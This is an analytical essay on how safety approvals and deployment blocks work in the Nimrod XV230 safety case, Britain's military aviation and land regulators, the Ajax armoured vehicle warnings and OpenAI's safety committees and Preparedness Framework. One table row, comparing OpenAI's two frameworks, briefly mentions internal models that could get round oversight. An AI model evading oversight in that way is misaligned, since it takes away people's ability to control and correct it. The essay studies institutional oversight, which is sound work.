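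### How three organisations approved an unfinished safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI now uses safety cases for AI models. Britain made them compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun in April 2001. It lasted until March 2005 and cost more than £400,000.

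BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. It listed the hazards, then had until 31 January 2004 to show how to control them. The Nimrod project team, the ministry office that kept the aircraft flying, carried out the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser, but its customer was the project team, which wanted the safety case finished.

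According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems rushed the work and cut corners. It left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot-air pipe, H73, was in both groups. For many of the open hazards, BAE Systems had recommended only further work.

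At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job, and Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative, then signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team also signed off without reading them carefully. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the handover and sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

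The project team still had to deal with the open hazards. It rated H73 as "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave thought plainly wrong. According to a BBC report copied in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, the team leader later told the inquest that the hazard assessment had contained a mistake and that, with hindsight, the Nimrod would not have passed as safe to fly.

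The team also had a warning in November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, when the same kind of hot-air pipe burst aboard another Nimrod, XV227. But almost everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted "full responsibility" for failing to apply its own procedures properly, and apologised.

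An outside adviser, QinetiQ, had to review and sign off the work on the Nimrod, which on paper gave the aircraft better protection than many American weapons had. But QinetiQ signed without knowing what was in the reports, so its signature was worthless as evidence. The US Navy's submarine auditors avoid this problem by selecting critical parts and tracing each one's history themselves.

### The trouble with paper safety

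Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Project teams paid consultants to write them, some of whom had never seen the equipment. The documents were long, partly to justify the consultants' fees, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as deadly ones. Auditors checked whether a team had followed the procedure but seldom asked whether the safety argument was sound.

The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, were the people most likely to know where the aircraft leaked, but none of them had helped with its safety case and very few knew it existed.

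Lord Cullen had already heard much the same criticism of railway safety cases in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which reported in 2001. One inspector told him that hiring outside consultants to write them was "completely ineffective".

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable if people used them to help them think. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", because a team that sets out to prove an aircraft safe tends to conclude that it is. He also said they should be short and easy to understand, and that the people who fly and repair the aircraft should have a major part in writing them.

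He also wanted the regulator and the armed services to write risk cases in-house, which is a less convincing remedy. It was the ministry's own project team that called H73 tolerable. A regulator that had helped write a risk case would also find it harder to criticise. Involving people who know the aircraft is a good idea, but someone else still has to read the risk case and try to prove it wrong.

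### Savings targets and airworthiness

Haddon-Cave blamed the ministry's leaders as well as the people who signed. The review's chapter on the ministry, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, argues that years of budget cuts and reorganisation had pushed aside airworthiness, the work of keeping aircraft safe to fly.

The cuts followed a defence review in 1998. The ministry merged the three services' support organisations in 2000 and told the new body to reduce its costs by 20 per cent, or £1.863 billion, within about five years. Management consultants warned in 2002 that each day of delay would cost £1.7 million. A former senior RAF officer recalled that getting ahead in the 1990s had meant being on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget".

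The ministry had good warning about the Nimrod itself. In July 1998 an RAF review team reported that the fleet had too few people and was losing experience. It said keeping old aircraft safe with shrinking resources would need very attentive managers. Officials dismissed this as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

Until 2000 the RAF had a chief engineer, who personally questioned the officers in charge of each type of aircraft about its safety. One former official said "you would get skinned alive" for not knowing the state of your fleet. The ministry abolished the post, which ended these reviews. The remaining audits concentrated on procedure. One in February 2004 called the Nimrod team's safety management "comprehensive and robust". Another in September 2005, a year before the crash, was also favourable.

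Perhaps the most telling document is the November 2003 letter that gave the Nimrod team leader his formal responsibilities. It heavily emphasised the savings and reorganisation program, and airworthiness came last in its 31 paragraphs. The team leader was also his own project engineer, so he was responsible for cost and schedule while also being expected to check himself on safety. Until 2005 his immediate superiors were a navigator, a supply officer and a pilot, none of them an engineer.

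This is strong evidence that the ministry's priorities had changed, but weaker evidence that the change caused the crash. Haddon-Cave admits that the effect of any single reform is hard to trace. One of the ten he lists, the removal of a layer of senior supervision in April 2005, came after the safety case was complete, so it cannot explain the safety case's faults. Ministry cuts also do not explain why BAE Systems hid its unfinished work.

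The reorganisation does explain why nobody above the project team caught the mistake. The ministry had deliberately given project leaders more freedom while removing the senior engineers who used to question them. Haddon-Cave wrote that responsibility for risk had spread so widely that there was "everyone involved but no-one responsible".

### The new regulator and the duty holders

The ministry had considered an independent regulator before the crash. A working group set up after the 1998 defence review recommended a single Defence Safety Authority, but the ministry did not create one. In December 2005 another study concluded that a separate authority for military aviation was unnecessary, though it suggested revisiting the question in two years.

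After Haddon-Cave's report, the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010. Its first head, Air Marshal Timo Anderson, said it would combine the ministry's existing aviation regulators into one independent body, DefenceTalk reported. According to its *MAA01 Issue 11*, the authority writes the safety rules for military flying, checks that people follow them, and enforces them.

The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) has real power to block deployment. A new type of military aircraft normally needs a certificate from the MAA, and the service that will fly it must then issue its own release. Firms that design or maintain the aircraft also need the MAA's approval, which it can withhold, suspend or withdraw. A project team can no longer choose and pay the only outsider who checks its work.

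Duty holders, rather than the authority, decide whether each day's flying is safe enough. They are named officers who are personally answerable for risk to life in the flying they control, and they serve at three levels, from the officer running a base or flying unit, through a senior commander, to the head of the service. Each must make sure that risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, and must stop the flying or refer the risk upwards if they are not.

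The American officials who sign for known hazards buy the weapons, while duty holders command the people who fly. Duty holders are therefore more likely to know the crews and to face their families after an accident. But they also have missions to carry out, so a commander who badly needs an aircraft may be as reluctant to ground it as a program manager with a deadline. The system mainly prevents people from spreading a decision so widely that nobody is responsible for it.

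### The cadet gliders that stopped flying

In April 2014, the new system grounded all 146 gliders and motor gliders that the Air Cadets, a youth organisation run by the RAF, used to teach teenagers to fly. Three months earlier, a group captain had become the delivery duty holder, the lowest of the three levels of duty holder, for cadet gliding, according to *Air cadets gliding school opens* (2014).

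A review then raised doubts about whether the gliders were airworthy. An official update, copied in the forum thread *And this won’t help the situation*, shows that an officer responsible for gliding quickly recommended a pause to the commander of the RAF's training group. Another forum thread, *Air Cadets grounded?*, traces the decision to a formal notice to duty holders dated 17 April. The officers answerable for the flying therefore seem to have made the decision without an order from the regulator.

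By late May the RAF had a repair plan and expected a phased return to flying. But two years later cadets still had no gliding, and the number of cadets had fallen, FLYER (2016) reported. The ministry had failed to find an affordable way to repair every glider, so it decided to recover at least 73 Viking gliders and up to 15 Vigilant motor gliders, and to disband 14 of the 25 volunteer squadrons. It recovered only six Vigilants before giving up on the rest, according to a notice copied in *Gliding "paused"*.

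The gap lasted a decade for some volunteers. One squadron last flew from its old airfield in 2014 and took up its first cadet from a new one on 1 September 2024, according to RAF Air Cadets' *Gliding continues upwards at RAF Little Rissington*.

Most of the delay came from the gliders' poor condition, which the decision to ground them revealed but did not cause. The Honourable Company of Air Pilots' *New funding initiative for Air Cadet aircraft needed* (2016) blamed poor management of a maintenance contract. As with the submarine Boise, the block lasted for years because nobody could produce evidence that the equipment was safe, and repairs were slow and expensive.

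The gliders are an easy test in one respect, because no military operation depended on them. The Nimrod was needed in Afghanistan, and the fleet kept flying after XV230 exploded. The coroner recommended grounding the fleet until engineers had made certain repairs. Haddon-Cave disagreed, arguing that the coroner had misunderstood what "as low as reasonably practicable" means. Haddon-Cave may have been right about the law, but the contrast with the gliders suggests that a duty holder will find it much harder to ground an aircraft that troops rely on.

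### How independent the regulator is

The Military Aviation Authority is part of the Ministry of Defence, which it regulates. Its original charter, issued by the ministry, called it "independent and autonomous". The Defence Secretary appointed its director general, who reported to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. This made the regulator independent of the project teams and flying units, but not of the minister, who has ultimate responsibility for defence safety and could presumably overrule it.

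The charter that gives the British authority its powers is also much easier to change than a law. The Defence Secretary signed it and a later Defence Secretary can replace it, whereas only Congress can repeal the statute that created the Pentagon's testing office. Britain has no equivalent of the American law that requires the testing director to send findings to legislators, so Parliament may not hear about an override unless the ministry or the regulator publishes it.

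An external audit panel checked the Military Aviation Authority against Haddon-Cave's recommendations in about 2012. According to an annex the authority published, the panel found that duty holders understood the regulator's role and recognised "its independence and authority". This is encouraging, but it only reflects how the people being regulated saw the regulator about two years after it began. The finding would be stronger evidence if the panel had examined a dispute over an aircraft that ministers urgently wanted. Haddon-Cave praised the authority in 2013, but he was hardly a neutral judge because he had proposed it.

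On 1 April 2015 the ministry placed the aviation authority under a new Defence Safety Authority, together with its regulators for fire safety and for other equipment, including armoured vehicles such as Ajax. The idea came from Lord Levene's 2011 report on defence reform, according to *New Defence Safety Authority launched today*. The new body also investigates deaths and serious accidents.

*Formation of Defence Safety Authority (DSA)* explains that the head of the merged authority answers directly to the Defence Secretary, without a civil servant in between. But the aviation regulator now reaches the minister through that person, who is also responsible for many other kinds of safety. Haddon-Cave had criticised the ministry for treating airworthiness as just another part of health, fire and environmental safety. The merger carries some of the same risk, although the aviation regulator has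 kept its own staff and rules.

Putting accident investigators and regulators under the same head creates another difficulty, because an investigation may find that a regulator approved something it should have refused. In British civil aviation, separate organisations do the two jobs.

The Ministry of Defence's *Charter for the Defence Safety Authority* (2015) called the body an "internal Regulator", but the 2023 charter calls it "independent". Both promise it freedom from "undue financial, political, or operational pressures". The 2023 charter also requires the ministry to provide "sufficient resources", but a similar requirement in American law did not protect the Pentagon's testing office from the cuts of 2025.

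The Defence Safety Authority says it is still part of the ministry and is led by an RAF air marshal, Alan Gillespie. Serving officers understand military flying, but many will also have friends and former colleagues in the units they regulate.

The regulator's recent work on drones shows that it prefers finding a way to approve an aircraft to refusing it. In October 2026 its head of regulation and certification, Commodore Neil Mathieson, told companies that it had always found "a route to yes" for uncrewed systems (Allison, 2026, *We have always found a route to yes, says air regulator*). This need not make the regulator weak, because it can greatly improve an aircraft without ever issuing a final refusal. Protector, a large drone designed to share airspace with airliners, needed sustained work before it won approval.

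Protector is also the only one of Britain's roughly 180 uncrewed systems with a certificate. Mathieson said that whether an aircraft needs one depends on its size, speed, complexity and role, and most British drones fall below the threshold. That is reasonable for a small drone with nobody aboard. He expects larger drones to have to meet the same standards as crewed aircraft, but said the armed forces were not yet asking for them.

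## Britain's Ajax armoured vehicle and warnings that were not acted on

Ajax is a family of six tracked vehicles that the British Army ordered to replace a reconnaissance fleet more than 40 years old. In 2020, no regulator had to certify an armoured vehicle before soldiers drove it, whereas Britain's aviation regulator can refuse to certify an aircraft. From late 2019, soldiers testing Ajax complained of severe vibration, but they kept driving it until November 2020, apart from a break for the first COVID-19 lockdown.

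The program has shrunk, fallen behind schedule and become more expensive. *The cost-effective delivery of an armoured vehicle capability* (National Audit Office, 2011) describes a plan for about 1,300 vehicles, with the first in service from 2017. General Dynamics had won the design contract in July 2010. In September 2014, before the company had finished the design work, the Ministry of Defence ordered 589 vehicles from it. Ordering early secured £600 million in savings and a further £125 million discount, but it meant building vehicles while testers were still looking for faults.

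The ministry planned to reach initial operating capability, a first usable batch of vehicles with trained crews, in July 2020, but did not declare it until November 2025. Civil Service World put the cost at £5.5 billion in 2023. The cost is now more than £8 billion, or over £14 million per vehicle, according to *British Army's Ajax cost now exceeds £14m per vehicle* (Thomas, 2026).

### Who had to sign

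Soldiers could not use Ajax without a signed safety case, but everyone who signed it wanted the vehicle. In one part, General Dynamics and Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), the Ministry of Defence's purchasing body, certified that the design was safe. In the other, DE&S and the Army certified that the vehicle was safe to operate. The land safety regulator, part of the Defence Safety Authority, required a safety case but had no role in approving one.

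The design part was signed in December 2019 with an unusual qualification. The signatories admitted they lacked full evidence that the design was safe, but argued that limits on how crews used the vehicle would make it safe to operate.

These limits depended heavily on a General Dynamics spreadsheet. Crews entered details such as speed and terrain to work out how long they could safely drive. If the spreadsheet underestimated the vibration, a crew could follow it exactly and still stay aboard too long. The company had supplied most of the spreadsheet's data, which came from a fairly small set of tests and left out some sources of noise and vibration.

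Noise in Ajax vehicles peaked at about 117 decibels. The legal limit at the ear is 87, so the soldiers' hearing depended on their headsets. In October 2019 crews switched from General Dynamics' headsets to the Army's standard model, which did not count as protective equipment.

### The warnings, from 2018 to 2021

David King, the Ministry of Defence's director of health, safety and environmental protection, reconstructed the warnings in the ministry's *HS&EP Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021). Clive Sheldon, a barrister, then examined why they had not reached senior people in *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (2023). The table combines their chronologies and follows Sheldon where the dates differ. Dstl is the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The program's senior responsible owner was the Army official accountable for delivering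 it.

| Date | Who warned whom | What they found or wanted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | DE&S warned the Army | High vibration, needing a redesign in the longer term | Crews relied on the spreadsheet |
| December 2019 | The trials unit's commander warned DE&S and Army program staff | A rapid engineering fix | General Dynamics disputed the problem, and the ministry's teams decided to collect data during trials |
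| January 2020 | Dstl wrote to DE&S engineers | The spreadsheet might underestimate noise and vibration | DE&S kept using it |
| February 2020 | The commander wrote to the Army's capability directorate | No trials under the existing controls | DE&S experts reassured him, and trials began on 9 March |
| May 2020 | The land regulator's staff wrote to DE&S and the Army's equipment safety officer | An immediate stop, pending a review and audit | The regulator's acting head withdrew the report within a day |
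| May 2020 | The Army's own safety team wrote to the equipment safety officer | Ajax was "not demonstrably safe" | DE&S and the Army signed the last part of the safety case in July |
| July and August 2020 | Eight soldiers went to the medical centre | Possible vibration injuries and hearing loss | DE&S limited time aboard |
| August and September 2020 | DE&S staff, then the Institute of Naval Medicine, reported to DE&S | Injured crews, and excessive exposure after short drives | The DE&S team leader waited for firmer results |
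| September 2020 | The commander warned his superiors | No further trials until engineers found the cause | The senior responsible owner postponed them, but a cavalry regiment began training |
| November 2020 | The Army's noise specialists reported their tests | In some cases, crews could safely use the vehicle for only five minutes | The senior responsible owner banned driving |
| June 2021 | The commander wrote to the major general above him, and outside testers sent a draft report | He would no longer accept the risk, and vibration quickly exceeded limits | The senior responsible owner stopped all use |

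Sheldon attributes both bans to the senior responsible owner, with DE&S issuing the formal notices. The November ban followed the Army's own noise tests. Trials resumed early in 2021 with better hearing protection. The second ban, on 25 June 2021, followed tests by Millbrook Proving Ground, an independent company whose findings General Dynamics disputed.

By December 2021, King had identified 310 people exposed to noise and vibration from Ajax. Of these, 238 had returned to duty with no effect on their health and 17 were still seeing specialists. Another 11 needed long-term limits on noise exposure, though seven had hearing problems before they worked on Ajax. Four had left the forces, some for reasons related to hearing loss, and 40 had declined an assessment or not yet had one. King thought Ajax might have contributed to the hearing loss but could not establish that it had.

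### Warnings that did not reach the generals

The lieutenant colonel who commanded the trials unit was the duty holder for the trials and could formally refer a risk to the major general who ran the Army's capability directorate. He did not do this until June 2021, when he listed 167 incidents of pain, harm or injury over the previous year.

In emails in December 2019 and again two months later, he compared the plan to expose crews and check their health afterwards to Chernobyl. He sent the emails to DE&S, the program team and officers in the directorate, and expected them to tell the major general, but they expected him to use the formal route if the danger was serious. He told Sheldon he had understood that the formal route was for cases where a superior could add controls that he could not, and he had none to suggest.

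The major general remembered hearing that some soldiers had "tingly feet" that recovered within an hour. Sheldon found that before the autumn of 2020, nobody had told the major general in writing about the problem in the trials.

DE&S also held back strong evidence. In August 2020 its staff reported that crews had suffered short-term ear damage after only hours in the vehicle, and quoted one description of a spine that felt as though it was "coming out of body". The team leader did not pass this to his superior because the report was provisional and its author was not a specialist. Poor record-keeping also made it look as though nobody was hurt. He had searched for central records of injuries and found none, but the trials unit had been reporting incidents in batches without the proper forms, and only 12 had reached the Army's incident cell by November 2020.

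Ministers and Parliament heard a much more favourable account of the program. Ministers received a briefing in May 2020 that described Ajax as on course for full service by 2025 and left out the unresolved safety concerns. On 20 October a general told the House of Commons Defence Committee that Ajax was coming into service "as we speak". The senior responsible owner banned driving 20 days later, and the procurement minister learned of the noise problem only then. Sheldon found no deliberate deception and attributed much of the misleading reporting to optimism and slow drafting.

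### Warnings that DE&S discounted

DE&S received Dstl's letter and the commander's objections in time to postpone the first trials. Its staff called the crews' complaints anecdotal and wanted measurements that would persuade General Dynamics. The company's own crews had driven about 10,000 kilometres without reporting an injury, so the evidence conflicted.

DE&S argued that the trials would settle the question. This was reasonable in principle, since engineers often need people aboard a vehicle to find its faults, but the trials began without the instruments General Dynamics had agreed to fit. King saw no evidence that the company ever installed them. The soldiers took the risk without producing the measurements that were supposed to justify it, and DE&S had to bring in the Institute of Naval Medicine that summer.

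King concluded that the evidence, taken together, had been enough to justify halting the trials. He also found that DE&S had not accurately passed on the experts' opinions in its advice to the Army. The officer who signed the final part of the safety case for the Army on 16 July 2020 had been in his job for a few weeks and told Sheldon he had not seen the regulator's withdrawn report. His predecessor had received it but had left the job after about three months.

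Sheldon found that the emphasis on time led to compromises on safety and influenced decisions to continue the trials. An earlier senior responsible owner had told his staff to treat the July 2020 deadline "like the Olympics", as a date nobody could move. By September 2019 the Army's program director put the chance of meeting it at 10 per cent, even with a reduced definition of success, while official reports still called it "achievable".

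### Advice that could not stop a trial

Experts from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) could only advise the project team at Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), which had engaged them and could decide how much weight to give their advice. DE&S also discouraged them from taking a range of technical concerns directly to the Army's safety team.

Members of the Army's safety team went to the land regulator in the spring of 2020 because they felt that DE&S was not listening. The regulator's staff wrote a report that listed 11 safety issues, starting with vibration. Their acting head withdrew it because nobody had checked its quality, the evidence was thin and DE&S had not had a chance to respond. These criticisms were fair, but they were also reasons to finish the report quickly. Instead, a senior official at the Defence Safety Authority paused the work in June, and the regulator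 never reissued the report.

Sheldon accepted that the withdrawal was in good faith and that the Army and DE&S had not forced it, but he thought the program's political sensitivity had made senior people at the authority more cautious. Even if the report had stood, DE&S and the Army could have signed the safety case, since they did not need the regulator's approval.

The lieutenant colonel had the clearest responsibility to stop the trials. In February 2020 he accepted the controls DE&S offered, and crew members could stop driving if they felt symptoms. But Sheldon thought it unrealistic to expect an officer of that rank to halt the Army's largest program without much more support from above.

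King recommended giving the land regulator the resources to certify vehicles, on the model of the aviation regulator. That would have shifted the burden of proof to the program from soldiers, who in 2020 had to prove that Ajax was hurting them. But the regulator would also have needed its own engineers and measurements, because a certificate based on General Dynamics' spreadsheet, which DE&S relied on, would have been little more reliable than the safety case.

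### Did Ajax meet its requirements?

The contract required Ajax to comply with Britain's workplace rules on noise and vibration. These rules limit a person's exposure, which depends on the vehicle, the time spent aboard and the hearing protection worn. King found them too imprecise to guide the design of a complex vehicle, and the ministry had no standard of its own. DE&S had checked the company's evidence of compliance and relied on it for the safety case in 2019.

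By 2021 the ministry maintained that Ajax was not fit for purpose and did not meet the contract. General Dynamics told Sheldon that the vehicle's performance was not the root cause of the complaints, and that independent tests supported this. King blamed several things, including the tracks, the engine mounting, inconsistent build quality and the Army's headsets, which the ministry had supplied. Neither he nor Sheldon ruled on who had broken the contract. RUSI, a London defence think tank, concluded that the ministry, the Army, DE&S and industry had all contributed to the program's failures.

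Some senior Army officers also rejected King's finding that the Army tacitly expected soldiers to put up with harm. They said that armoured vehicles are always uncomfortable and that nobody had knowingly injured anyone. Yet in December 2019 the trials unit had warned that the plan would "knowingly expose soldiers to what we believe to be excessive vibration".

The official view of the vehicle improved in 2023. In January the ministry's top civil servant told MPs that it had found a "workable solution" to the noise and vibration, and that Ajax had passed its user trials. *Ministerial statement on Ajax Lessons Learned Review*, given later that year by the procurement minister, Cartlidge, repeated the Defence Secretary's view that the program had "turned a corner". Markson (2023) reported in *MoD creates more routes for officials to raise safety concerns following review* that by November the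 ministry had carried out half of Sheldon's recommendations and given officials more ways to raise safety concerns.

### Declared ready, then stopped again

On 4 November 2025 Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness, took the unusual step of asking five people for personal reassurance that Ajax was safe: the senior responsible owner, the head of the Army, his deputy, the commander of the Field Army and the ministry's head of armaments. Felstead (2026), in *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax*, takes this account from an official review by Jonathan Simcock, an engineering and project specialist. The five wrongly assured Pollard that the problems were in the past, and the next day he declared initial operating capability.

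Just over a week later Ajax joined Exercise Titan Storm on Salisbury Plain. The exercise stopped after eight days, when 33 soldiers had reported symptoms of noise and vibration injuries. Felstead does not name the person who ordered the halt. The ministry commissioned Simcock's review the same month.

The program was slow to restart. In June 2026 Pollard told Parliament that the ministry planned to resume trials with a limited number of vehicles under tight controls, according to Lrytas' *Dešimtmetį trunkančios bėdos* (2026).

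Simcock published his findings on 30 November 2026. He concluded that Ajax was well short of the quality needed for real operations when Pollard made the declaration. Its many design and build faults made it unreliable and hard to operate. Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026) reports that Simcock found no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden safety concerns from ministers. He did criticise their optimism and failure to listen. Sheldon had already described many of the organisational faults Simcock found, even though the leadership had completely changed in between.

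This is strong evidence that replacing people and adding ways to complain had not been enough. It also shows the limits of referring a question to the most senior level. Pollard asked the right people about safety, but they were all responsible for buying Ajax or bringing it into service, and their reassurance was wrong.

Pollard accepted the findings and kept the program. He approved another £2.2 billion, mostly for maintenance and support. Some of it would fund changes such as an automatic track tensioner and better crew comfort, if trials show that they work. General Dynamics described the deal as a long-term contract to maintain and upgrade the fleet. Limited training has resumed, and Pollard said the next steps would depend on evidence rather than "artificial timelines".

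Lieutenant General Zac Stenning, the commander of land forces, admitted that "we did not listen well enough". General Dynamics must now report to Pollard's office every 30 days on its work to improve quality. These reports could alert a minister to problems much sooner than in 2020, but they come from the manufacturer, so he will still need another way to hear from the crews.

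## OpenAI's safety committees and their record

OpenAI's chief executive decides whether to release a model, or names someone else to decide. A staff body, the Safety Advisory Group, makes a recommendation first. The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee can halt a release that the chief executive wants. Before either group existed, OpenAI and its largest backer, Microsoft, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve major new models.

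### The joint board with Microsoft

The Deployment Safety Board had members from both OpenAI and Microsoft, and it had to approve a major new model before customers could use it. Formally, this gave it more power than the US Navy's explosives safety board has. But the companies have published little about who sat on it, how it voted or who could overrule it.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without the joint board's approval. The New York Times reported the test in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, then acknowledged that it had, and that the joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says that one of OpenAI's directors heard about the test from an employee, after a long board meeting in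 which Altman had not mentioned it.

Hagey also reports two disputes over what Altman told colleagues about the joint board. That winter he assured the directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who studied AI policy, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. In 2023, before the release of GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version, Altman told the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that the legal department thought the joint board did not need to review it. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who did not know where Altman had got that idea.

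Both stories about Altman come largely from people involved in his later removal, so they call for some caution. Microsoft's admission is firmer evidence. In India and in the argument over GPT-4 Turbo, executives could treat the review as unnecessary and proceed without having to overrule a refusal. OpenAI later closed part of this gap. The Safety Advisory Group now decides whether the company's safety framework covers a model when that is unclear.

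### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors voted to remove Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had full legal power to do this because a non-profit controlled the company, its directors had a duty to pursue its mission of making AI benefit humanity, and investors had no vote.

The board's decision to fire Sam Altman lasted five days. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit. Many of them also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

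The directors were not trying to stop a particular model, so this was a poor test of a safety block. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI, attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which suggests that the mistrust was at least partly about safety. Either way, the directors could not enforce their strongest power, firing the chief executive, once the staff and the main investor refused to accept it. Delaying one model would affect employees much less than losing their chief executive, so a safety committee may have a better chance of enforcing its decision.

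### The Safety Advisory Group

A month later, on 18 December 2023, OpenAI adopted the first version of its safety framework. The framework created the Safety Advisory Group and a preparedness team, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. The second and current version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or badly injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

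OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to harm on that scale: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. It sets two thresholds for each. A model with High capability would make an existing danger significantly worse and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with Critical capability would create a new kind of danger and needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it.

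Staff first run automated tests and send the advisory group a report on what the model can do. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for more thorough tests. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes.

This is an advisory board. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who settles any disagreement within the group. The group gives its guidance to those same leaders "for final decisions" (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). They may reject it or decide without the group's participation. OpenAI specified that the group cannot "filibuster", so a slow or understaffed review need not delay a release.

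The chief executive, or a person he designates, also accepts any remaining risk. At the Pentagon, only senior officials can accept the most serious risks, and users must also agree. OpenAI lets one office accept every risk and requires nobody to agree on the public's behalf, so some reformers want to end leadership's power to override the group.

An employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, though OpenAI may limit this for very sensitive information. The company also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it does not promise to reveal that its leaders rejected the group's advice. An employee could therefore discover an override more easily than a customer or a regulator could.

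OpenAI may lower its own safety requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, when the board made the committee independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members at that point were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive.

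The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set conditions for not objecting to the change. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. California's attorney general secured the same power for the committee in a memorandum of understanding.

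The chief executive therefore cannot lawfully overrule the committee, though he can overrule the advisory group. The committee belongs to the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. When those directors decide safety and security questions, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's full board could presumably change the committee's members or decisions, as boards usually can.

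That makes the overlap between the two boards important. Kolter cannot sit on the corporation's board, although he can attend its meetings and see its papers. In September 2026 he was the only foundation director who was not also on the corporation's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics who have followed the restructuring. OpenAI had until late October to have a second. It had instead added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who serve on both boards and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The foundation also holds a stake in the corporation worth close to $200 billion, so a long delay to an important model could cost the foundation a lot of money.

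Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or the board resolution that sets out its authority, so outsiders cannot tell what counts as a "safety and security" decision. They also cannot tell whether the right would survive if OpenAI goes public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's corporate governance, but Delaware's published terms do not require the company to report a dispute over a release.

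Kolter testified about the committee's work in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. He recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or data before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back.

Kolter's comment is the best public evidence that an OpenAI safety body has held up a model. It also suggests that the committee routinely reviews models before release, which is better than waiting for a complaint. But he spoke of requesting a delay, although the committee has the power to order one, and the public does not know which models he meant, what worried the committee or how long OpenAI waited. If OpenAI agreed without an argument, it may respect the committee, or the committee may not have asked for much.

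### Two frameworks with different reach

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The two frameworks differ in several ways that affect decisions to block deployment.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
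|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Internal use | Covers significant agents used only inside OpenAI, if they substantially advance what AI can do | Covers models deployed externally, and internal ones "in some cases", for the risk that they get round oversight |
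| Most dangerous models | Development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No deployment until safeguards bring the risk down to an acceptable level |
| Safety Advisory Group | Approves the threat models, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and judges the safeguards | Makes recommendations that inform OpenAI's written reasons for accepting a risk |
| Outside experts | OpenAI will work with them when it thinks a deployment needs deeper testing and they are available | OpenAI "may" ask for their views |

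Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework "watered-down" and notes that OpenAI risks penalties under California law for breaking it. The stronger promises on internal use are in the older document, which OpenAI wrote voluntarily. The criticism is fair, and probably the most important one for anyone worried about models that OpenAI never releases.

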